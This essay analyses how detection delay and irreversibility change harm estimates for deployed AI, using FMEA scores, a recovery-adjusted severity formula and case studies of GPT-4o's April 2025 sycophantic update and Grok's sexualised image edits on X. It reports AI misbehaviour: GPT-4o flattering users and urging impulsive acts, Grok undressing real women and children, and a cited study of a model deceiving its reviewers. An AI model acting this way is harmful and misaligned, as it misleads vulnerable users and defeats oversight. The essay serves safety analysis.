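# How detection delay and irreversibility change the assessment of harm from deployed AI models

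## What detection delay and irreversibility measure

Before releasing an AI model, developers try to estimate the harm it might do. The estimate helps them decide which tests the model must pass and how closely to monitor it after release. In its simplest form, the estimate is the probability of a failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences.

A score that multiplies probability by severity leaves out how long a fault goes undetected and whether its harm can be undone. Suppose a pharmacy uses a model to answer customers' questions, and the model overstates the dose of both a cough syrup and a blood-pressure tablet. The two faults are equally likely, and an overdose of either medicine is equally dangerous, so both faults get the same score. A pharmacist notices the syrup fault within an hour, turns the model off and phones the eleven customers who saw the wrong dose. Nobody notices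 the tablet fault for a year. By then several thousand people have seen it, the pharmacy has deleted most of the conversations, and some customers have lasting injuries.

The tablet fault may have deserved a higher severity rating. An assessor could only have known that by estimating how long the fault would stay hidden and how much anyone could repair afterwards, and the score does not require either estimate.

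### From onset to repair

An incident starts at its onset, when the model first produces the harmful output or takes the harmful action. Detection occurs when someone able to act recognises the harm. Detection latency is the time from onset to detection, and response latency is the time from detection to containment, when somebody stops the source. Containment prevents further harm from that source but doesn't address the harm already done, which requires remediation. Residual harm is whatever remains after both.

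Detection delay ends only when someone able to act learns of the problem. A customer of the pharmacy may suspect on the first evening that the dose is wrong, but the customer cannot turn the assistant off, so the delay continues until a complaint reaches the pharmacist. If the fault lies in the underlying model, the pharmacist may still have to persuade the company that built it. Investigators therefore need to specify who knew at each point on the timeline. Otherwise, two honest investigators could report delays of six hours and three weeks for the same incident, one counting to the customer's suspicion and the other to the developer's.

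Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, considered detection latency as a criterion for deciding which incidents deserve international attention, but left it out because it is a property of the monitoring and not of the incident. Latency does depend on the monitoring, which is a reason to include it when estimating harm before release. The same model will do more damage if it is poorly monitored, and at that stage the developer can still choose how well to monitor it.

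Failures can stay hidden for weeks, even from people who are looking for them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on several language models. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator showed it to be healthy. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) and 827 further checks on its configuration, yet about 70% of the failures were discovered because a person read the output and saw that something was wrong.

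In one of Wu's cases, a component could not find a file it needed and ran without its filter for five days. It recorded the problem in its log, but nobody read the entry. In another case, an error page got into the text that a language model was summarising, and the model turned it into a fluent but false report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was worse than no report, because it could mislead the reader. Wu argues that incident reports should always record how long a failure went unnoticed and who eventually noticed it.

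These figures cannot give a typical delay for AI incidents, because they come from one system with one operator and Wu collected only failures that had a silent phase. They also leave out any failure that is still silent. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, describes the same gap on a larger scale. Crashes and error codes set off alarms, and engineers fix them. A wrong answer that arrives with a normal success code passes every standard health check, so it rarely reaches the issue trackers and post-mortems from which people later count failures. This is a problem for the two-number score, because its probability usually comes from past counts, which understate how often the failures with the longest delays occur.

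Noticing a fault and responding to it are also separate abilities, at least in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, they did so 58.8% of the time. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so detection exceeded the false alarm rate by about 64 percentage points for explicit errors and 32 for plausible wrong values. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their plans more often, and they recovered at the same rate. Telling the agents to check each result did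 not improve detection. The six models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind current ones, so the percentages may have changed. The difference between noticing and responding is still a good reason to measure detection latency and response latency separately.

Some harms have no clear onset from which to measure detection delay. A chatbot that slightly worsens the delusions of a small share of its users, week after week, has no identifiable first harmful output. Gomez and colleagues call such a continuing low-level harm across many people a standing condition. An observer can only watch whether its rate is rising.

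### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers had a way to put detection into a risk score long before anyone deployed a language model. The US armed forces set out the procedure in 1949, and aerospace firms, carmakers and hospitals later took it up under the name failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. A team breaks a product or process into steps, lists the ways each step can fail (the failure modes), and works out the causes and effects of each. It then gives every failure mode three ratings from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

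risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high rating on the detection scale means that a failure is hard to find. The wording of the scales varies by field. The version below comes from *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applied the method to university examinations.

| Rating | Severity | Occurrence | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Almost never | Almost certain |
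| 3 | Slight | Very slight | High |
| 5 | Moderate | Low | Medium |
| 8 | Extreme | High | Very slight |
| 10 | Hazardous | Almost certain | Almost impossible |

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) rates two failures of a model that looks for lesions in scans of cancer patients. The first has an occurrence of 3, a severity of 8 and a detection rating of 10, because staff would be very unlikely to notice it. Multiplied together, these ratings give 240. The second produces output that is more or less plainly faulty, and has a severity of 5 and a detection rating of 3. Even with the highest occurrence rating, 10, its product would be 150. Without the detection rating, the second failure could rank above the first, because it would score up to 50 and the first would score 24.

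The same reasoning applies to failures that nobody has yet had to deal with in practice. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses the method on a model that has learned in training to deceive its reviewers. Severity is catastrophic, occurrence is low but above zero, and detection is extremely unlikely by definition, because successful deception is hard for reviewers to see. Two of the three ratings are near the top of their scales, which is enough to justify a lot of work on a failure that may never happen. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) goes further by pairing each failure mode with signals that could reveal it. It lists unclear escalation paths and excessive trust in automation among the factors that determine whether anyone detects and contains a technical fault.

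A standard objection, and a good one, is that the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the ratings treats it as if it were. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) shows that the three scales allow 1,000 combinations of ratings but only 120 distinct products, so very different problems can get the same score. Quality Digest (2020) describes two problems that both score 240. The first has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 3, which means that inspectors will catch almost all the defective parts, but those that escape can kill. The second has a severity of 3, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 10, so hardly anyone will catch the defects, but the worst they can do is annoy a customer.

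Small changes in a rating have equally arbitrary effects. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that ratings of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detection multiply to 192, and so do ratings of 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first product and 24 to the second. They also tested the method on two hospital teams who were rating the risks of two antibiotics. Neither team listed omitted doses as a possible failure, so no scoring rule could have accounted for them, although they were the most common failure in the hospitals' own incident database.

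The car industry has largely accepted the objection to multiplying the ratings. AIAG, the American trade body whose manual suppliers follow, had already suggested that they not use the product of the ratings as their main measure of risk (AIAG, 2008). Its 2019 handbook, written with its German counterpart, replaces the product with a table of "action priorities" that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, and least to detection. In a Quality Digest example, improving a detection rating from 8 to 2 leaves the priority at "high". A failure that physically cannot occur gets a low priority even if it would be fatal and impossible to detect.

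I do not think this objection rules out scoring detection, because it applies to the arithmetic and not to the three ratings. Wheeler would keep the ratings and list failures by severity first, then occurrence, then detectability.

Multiplication is valid for quantities with a true zero, such as hours, people and probabilities, which suggests measuring detection in those units instead of ranks.

The detection rating has a different weakness for deployed models, because it covers only discovery in advance. For a carmaker, that means before the part ships. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a 2026 hospital study, it means before the next step of the process or before harm. A rating of 10 means the failure will probably go undetected until after that point, but it doesn't distinguish between a failure found an hour later and one found a year later. None of the three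 ratings records whether anyone could then repair the damage.

### Severity with a recovery term

A formula from 2026 supplies the missing term. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start from the way banks estimate losses on loans: the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the loan the bank fails to recover, times the amount outstanding. For an AI agent they substitute the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and the "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or money the action can reach. Recovery enters through severity:

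severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

ψ = P(detect in time) × P(remedy, given detection)

If a harm has magnitude 100 and the operator has a 90% chance of detecting it in time and an 80% chance of then repairing it, ψ is 0.72 and the severity falls to 28. If the chance of detection is only 30%, ψ is 0.24 and the severity is 76. If repair is impossible, ψ is zero and the severity stays at 100 however good the detection is. Because ψ is the product of the two probabilities, spending more on monitoring reduces severity very little when repair is unlikely.

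The factors also tend to get worse together. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides the traces, and gains access to more systems. Nagaraj and Lee simulate such an attack in which the blast radius grows 2.5 times and ψ falls from 0.85 to 0.25, which raises the unrecovered share of each harm from 15% to 75%. Each harmful action then does 12.5 times as much damage, before counting the additional actions. In their simulation, averaging each factor separately and multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per episode, while the true figure is $1,775. The dollar amounts are illustrative, but this method should underestimate the loss wherever a single cause makes all the factors worse.

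They argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm. A bank can hold capital against a bad loan because later money makes up for lost money, but no reserve can undo the theft of records. Their proof assumes that human review cannot intercept the irreversible action. In many deployments it can; a clerk may hold a bank transfer before it leaves, and in their own earlier simulation, reviewers block some irreversible transfers. The conclusion also concerns a single act. A model that gives out wrong doses does irreversible harm to one customer at a time, so finding the fault after the tenth customer still limits the number of people affected.

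### How reach grows with delay

Reach is the number of people, systems or records that the harmful output has touched by a given time. Let r be the number of harmful outputs per hour at onset, and let T be the number of hours until containment, so that T is the detection latency plus the response latency. If the output is steady and each item touches one new person, reach is

rT

If the output grows at a continuous rate g, the hourly rate after t hours is re^(gt), and adding this up from onset to containment gives

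r(e^(gT) − 1)/g

Suppose a model produces 100 harmful outputs an hour and 72 hours pass before anyone stops it. At a constant rate, it produces 7,200 harmful outputs in that time. If the rate instead doubles every 12 hours, the growth rate g is ln 2 divided by 12, or about 0.058 per hour, and the total is about 109,000.

| Hours until containment | Steady output | Output doubling every 12 hours |
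|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| 24 | 2,400 | 5,200 |
| 36 | 3,600 | 12,100 |
| 48 | 4,800 | 26,000 |
| 72 | 7,200 | 109,000 |

Halving the detection delay from 72 hours to 36 halves the total harm if harmful output is steady. If output doubles every 12 hours, it cuts the total by about 89%, because most of the harm occurs near the end, with just over half in the last 12 hours. Early containment also limits the error from a wrong forecast. An assessor who expects steady output when it is doubling underestimates the total by a factor of about 1.4 after 12 hours and about 15 after 72.

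An hour's delay before detection adds as much to the reach of a harm as an hour's delay between detection and containment, provided both fall at the same point on the curve. A developer gains little from excellent alarms if nobody is authorised to switch the model off.

The formulas can overstate or understate harm. Growth slows when a model runs out of new users, and a faster-growing harm may attract attention sooner, which shortens T. One person may also receive many harmful outputs, so counting outputs would overstate the number of people affected. The formulas can understate harm because people may copy an output and pass it on after containment, and neither formula counts the copies.

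### Four layers of restoration

Irreversibility is the degree to which people cannot remedy a harm with acceptable effort or expense. A single incident can be easy to reverse in one respect and impossible to reverse in another. Gomez and colleagues, in their test of incident-reporting criteria, divide irreversibility into four layers: containment, control, technical state and societal state. They do not give examples of these layers.

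Imagine a hospital that lets an AI agent manage its appointments, and an agent that begins cancelling scans it wrongly takes for duplicates.

- **Containment.** Staff turn the agent off, and it cancels no more scans.
- **Control.** The agent had changed the administrators' access rights, and the hospital has to get them back before its own staff can run the booking system again.
- **Technical state.** Engineers restore the deleted appointments from a backup, losing perhaps a few hours of entries.
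- **Societal state.** A patient whose scan came three months late has a tumour that surgeons could have removed in the spring. Other patients no longer trust the hospital's letters.

The hospital could truthfully say that it had fully restored the system even though the patient was no better off. A single value of ψ can't show this difference, because the chance of remedy may be close to one for the database and close to zero for the patient. Averaging the two would understate the chance for the database and, more worryingly, overstate it for the patient.

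Delay can also make a harm less reversible. If the hospital keeps its backups for 30 days, the cancelled appointments are easy to recover on day 29 and may be gone for good on day 31. The patient's prospects worsen more gradually, with no set date after which repair is impossible. Detection delay therefore affects the estimate of harm through both the number of people the harm reaches and the share of it that can still be repaired. When a loss would be permanent, waiting to learn more before acting has value, which economists call quasi-option value.

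Severity and permanence still need separate evidence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this for the largest harms. They argue that it is easier to show that AI could cause a disaster than to show that people could never recover from it, because the second claim requires explaining why every route to recovery would fail. They decline to assign FMEA scores to any of these harms. In the hospital example, likewise, the thousand cancelled scans show how far the fault reached, but someone still has to find out which patients can wait until next week for their scan without harm.

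## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: found in days, with effects that are harder to trace

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have been honest. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's main account of the incident, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That account gives enough dates to work out the detection delay.

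| Date in 2025 | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update | Onset |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete | |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises that the model is misbehaving | Detection |
| Late that night | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation | Partial containment |
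| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version | |
| About 24 hours later | The previous version is back for everyone | Containment |

Detection latency was about three days and response latency about two, although the new system prompt reduced the harm within hours. Some of the silent failures Wu documented lasted for weeks, so this correction was quick by comparison.

Detection was still slow compared with the release. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the update went out to all of them in roughly a day. That figure is an upper limit on the number of people affected, since some did not use ChatGPT that weekend and others made only simple requests, such as asking for a recipe. But most of the people the fault would ever affect could have encountered it by Saturday. Catching it a day earlier would have prevented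 many conversations with the new version but spared fewer people, because regular users had already talked to it. Releasing the update in steps, a remedy discussed later, would also have limited the number of people exposed.

Users made the fault easier to find by posting examples. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes his favourite, in which the model praised a Reddit user for a literal "shit on a stick". Few faults are that easy to recognise. Because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, it had not announced the update, and users who noticed something milder had no particular reason to suspect a new version.

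### Why the release tests missed it

OpenAI reviewed each new version in four ways. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. Its experts talked to the model at length. It ran safety evaluations, which could block a release. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. OpenAI then compared their ratings and how they used the model with those of users who still had the old version.

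The safety evaluations mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Sycophancy can harm a user who has asked for nothing dangerous. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but no release test measured it. The company was also researching emotional reliance on the model but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

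The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the offline evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test liked it. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees,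 according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, which matters for judging the company. In both, people who had used the model had reservations, and OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B results.

Those results were favourable partly because the updated model was sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers without the flattery, both when they judged hypothetical cases and when they talked to a model live. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more. According to The Decoder, the winning version in OpenAI's A/B tests won because users came back more often, which they also do when they are becoming dependent on a chatbot.

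A larger A/B test would not have helped. Suppose an update makes answers 3 points worse on a 100-point scale, but flattery adds 9 points to the ratings, so users rate the new version 6 points higher on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a test with 400 users in each group measures that 6-point gain with a margin of error of about 2.8 points. With 40,000 users in each group, the margin falls to about 0.3. The developer can then be much more certain that users prefer the new version, but still can't tell from the ratings that its answers are 3 points worse.

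Running the same test for longer would have had the same problem, so OpenAI could have shortened the delay only by measuring something else or listening to its testers. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the hands-on checks. OpenAI largely agreed. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good.

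Testers will sometimes be wrong, so a rule like this will hold back some harmless updates. That seems a minor drawback for a change of personality, because users would only wait an extra week for a slightly more pleasant chatbot, whereas a bad release would expose hundreds of millions of people to it within a day.

### What the rollback left in place

Restoring the old version took about 24 hours and completely reversed the change to the software, but it did not undo what users had already done or come to believe. A user who resigned on the Saturday because the model had praised a hopeless business plan would still have been out of a job on Tuesday, when the model would have given more sensible advice. If the model had agreed with a user's suspicions about a relative, the user would not necessarily have dropped them when its tone changed.

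OpenAI's two posts describe repairs to the model, the tests and the company's communication with users, but neither mentions any attempt to find the people who had the worst conversations or to tell them that the advice came from a faulty version. In the terms used earlier, this was containment without remediation. The remaining harm may have been small, but nobody has published a measurement.

The update's effect on users would be difficult to measure. An investigator would have to know what a user did after a conversation and what the same user would have done after talking to the previous version. The previous version is also an imperfect baseline, because the March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, according to The Decoder. Experiments show that sycophancy can increase trust after an interaction, which makes lasting dependence plausible, but they cannot show how many people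 a few days of it affected or for how long.

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation. The update was not released until late April, so it did not start whatever was happening to those people.

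### Users in distress as a standing condition

Unlike the update, which began and ended on specific days, the milder sycophancy before and after it had no start or end date. It is therefore better described as an ongoing condition, which a developer can track only by measuring how common it is.

OpenAI published a first set of such measurements in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), six months after the rollback, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society converted the first two percentages below into numbers of people, and the third is converted the same way.

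| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide covers more than the user figure, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. One person can also show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

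To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each sign, asked outside clinicians to review them, and estimated how many users and messages matched. It warns that the results could change materially as its methods improve. Estimates of rare conditions are especially sensitive to false positives. If 4 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis, and the system finds all four but also flags 3 of the other 9,996, it reports 7 cases per 10,000 instead of 4, even though it wrongly flags only 0.03% of users without those signs. The system can also miss people who never mention their symptoms.

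Even a perfect count of these users would not be a count of people whom ChatGPT had harmed. Some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and the figures include no comparison with similar people who don't. An estimate of the harm would need at least three factors:

people harmed per week = weekly users × share in distress × share of those whom the model's answers make worse

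OpenAI published estimates of the first two. For the third, it gave only relative changes in a related quantity, the rate of answers that fell short of its own guidelines. After an update to GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, that rate fell by an estimated 65% in conversations about psychosis and mania, by the same estimated amount in conversations about suicide, and by about 80% where users showed emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Among 560,000 people, a rate of 3.5% would leave 19,600 a week receiving a poor answer, and a rate of 0.35% would leave about 2,000.

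Clinicians also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers on severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but GPT-5 did better in all three areas. GPT-4o had therefore been giving many undesired answers that a later model could avoid, including outside the few days of the faulty update.

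The weekly figures also don't give the total number of people who showed signs of psychosis or mania over a year. That total would be 560,000 if the same 560,000 people showed signs every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. The true number must lie between these, and finding it would require following users over time.

A small test before release would probably miss a change in a condition this rare, even with the right measure. Suppose a new version raised the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.08%, or 80,000 more people a week. In a test on 10,000 users, the expected number would rise from 7 to 8, which nobody could distinguish from chance. With 600,000 users on each version, it would rise from 420 to 480, which is barely detectable. A larger sample helps here because the measure doesn't improve when users enjoy the flattery.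 Some of the monitoring for rare harms therefore has to happen after release, when enough people are using the model.

OpenAI was slower to deal with the ongoing problem than with the update. It had received the strange emails in March 2025, but it was October when it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. The New York Times found that the company had not seen the scale of the disturbing conversations. Reporting rules that depend on a single event can miss such harms, because no single day in those seven months would have looked like an incident.

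### What the lawsuits allege

Families have gone to court to try to trace the harm to particular conversations. In November 2025, lawyers for six adults and one teenager filed seven suits in California, four of them over people who had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In February 2026, a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

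By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families argue that it is a product, while OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case the stricter standards of product liability law would not apply. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to build dependence.

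These claims about causes and motives are allegations. In one ruling so far, a judge approved the lawyers who will lead the coordinated cases, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported in August. In another, a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. The judge found that overlap with the state cases did not justify a halt, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Neither ruling decides whether ChatGPT caused a death.

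The dates also give reason not to assume that the April update contributed to these deaths. Adam Raine, whose parents brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, died on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to his family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026). That was 13 days before the update. Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old in the Lebanese case, died in April 2026, a year after the rollback, and his family's suit describes conversations from that spring. Other plaintiffs may have used the faulty version. To attribute a death to that version, a court would need the conversations from those few days and some reason to think that the previous version would have answered differently.

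If the families are right, most of the harm came from how ChatGPT behaved over months, so the rollback would not have prevented it. OpenAI would have had to change or withdraw the model itself.

### The costs of withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after protests. It removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, which could be several hundred thousand people. The company presented both withdrawals as moves to newer models, not safety recalls, but a recall would have affected the people who relied on GPT-4o in much the same way.

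Some users had built their work around GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest against the model's first withdrawal. One user called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Others objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of tool even though they were paying customers.

About 27% of the posts (402) expressed a personal attachment to the model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English, including one from a user who had cried all morning and one from a user who compared the change to losing a companion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief at the loss of an attachment, which fits these comments better than it fits the complaints about broken workflows. Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than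 21,000 people signed a petition to keep the model before its final withdrawal.

Posts from a protest movement over-represent the most upset people, so they cannot show how common such distress was or how long it lasted. They do show that withdrawing a model can hurt people, probably including some of those whom a sycophantic model puts at risk, since users who depend on a model lose the most when it is withdrawn. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* quotes a researcher who saw users' attachment itself as a safety concern, because it can lead them to oppose the removal of a model that is bad for them.

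Detection delay affects how hard a harm is to contain as well as how much harm occurs. In April 2025 OpenAI removed a version that people had used for less than a week and replaced it with an almost identical one. When OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT, the model had been there for 15 months, long enough for people to build businesses around it and form something like friendships with it. A developer that finds a serious fault after that long can expect more resistance to a recall, and may be tempted to postpone it.

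Developers can avoid some of this harm. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the same movement, identified OpenAI's management of the transition as one theme of the discussion, including the length of notice and whether a suitable replacement was ready. A developer can prepare a replacement in advance, but giving notice is harder in an emergency because the faulty model stays in use until the notice period ends.

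## Grok's image editing in the winter of 2025–26: seen at once, stopped late

The fault in GPT-4o appeared in private conversations, and OpenAI took about three days to recognise it. Eight months later, Grok's image editing caused harm publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has its own account. A user can tag that account under someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok then posts the altered picture in the same thread, where anyone can see it, including the person in the photograph.

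In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that making and spreading such fake images used to take four steps: finding a suitable tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, users could do all of this with a single reply.

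### From launch to restriction

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches the image-editing feature |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use surges. The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, reports that users are undressing Bollywood actors and other women |
| 2 January 2026 | Requests peak. Reuters counts 102 attempts to undress women in ten minutes |
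| 3 January | News reports quote a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards" |
| 5 January | The British media regulator, Ofcom, contacts X |
| 9 January | X limits image generation by Grok's account to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X says Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing |

The dates of the launch and the two restrictions come from Gilmour (2026), *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*. A New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, dates the first restriction to 8 January. According to the newsletter Deepfake Watch, Reuters made its ten-minute count at the peak of the trend, but a count that short cannot show how many requests there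 were that day.

Grok had done this before the launch. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported the same misuse on 6 May 2025, and Grok began refusing such requests later that month, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. Deepfake Watch reports that in August 2025 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, warned xAI that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited". xAI could have tested the new feature before launch with the requests Maiberg had published.

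Neither restriction covered every way of editing images with Grok. After 9 January, people who did not pay could still use X's "edit image" button and Grok's own website and app. The website and app stayed open after 14 January too. Conger and colleagues found that on X, Grok now mostly refused to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok on X and examined 50,041 in which it had produced an image. In 1,526 of these, or 3.05%, Grok had still complied with a user's explicit request for an intimate image of a real person. Such cases occurred throughout the period. Three-quarters of them combined two or more kinds of edit, such as a new outfit and a new pose. Each edit can look harmless by itself, so a filter that checks one request at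 a time may miss the result.

The cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of them. X could therefore have prevented many of the remaining cases by stopping a few accounts, though their owners could have opened new ones.

### Noticing the harm and acting on it

The detection delay here depends on when X or xAI knew that users were undressing strangers. Musk's picture of 31 December shows that he was aware of the fashion for bikini edits, but not that he knew strangers were being targeted. Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that xAI was "urgently fixing" the lapses. That account posts what the chatbot writes, so this may not have been a statement by the company. The safest date is 5 January, when Ofcom asked both X and xAI what they had done to comply with British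 law, according to Fortune (2026).

If the company knew on 31 December, detection took 2 days and the wider restriction another 14. If it learned only from Ofcom, detection took 7 days and the restriction another 9. Either way, the company took longer to act than to notice, and the website and app were still open after the restriction.

Better monitoring would have gained xAI at most a week, and only if the company had acted on what it saw. Switching the feature off on the day of detection would have gained 9 to 14 days. xAI already had a remedy, since Grok had begun refusing much the same requests in May.

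The case also shows how failure mode and effects analysis can understate a risk when "detection" is misread. An assessor who took it to mean that somebody would notice the fault would have given Grok the best detection rating, 1. Even with the worst ratings for severity and occurrence, the product of the three ratings would be only 100, well below the 240 for missed lesions in cancer scans. If detection means discovery before any harm occurs, the rating should be close to 10, because each picture was public as soon as it existed. Neither rating accounts for the chance that the company sees the problem and leaves the feature on.

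It is not known why xAI waited, but a commercial motive and a shortage of staff could each explain the delay. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. Vergnolle notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate puts Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

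The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports under the Act and found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. Scaled up to all the images, these counts give estimates of 3,002,712 and 23,338, the totals reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

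Because the sample is so large, sampling error would move the first total by only about 30,000 either way. The second total depends on 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

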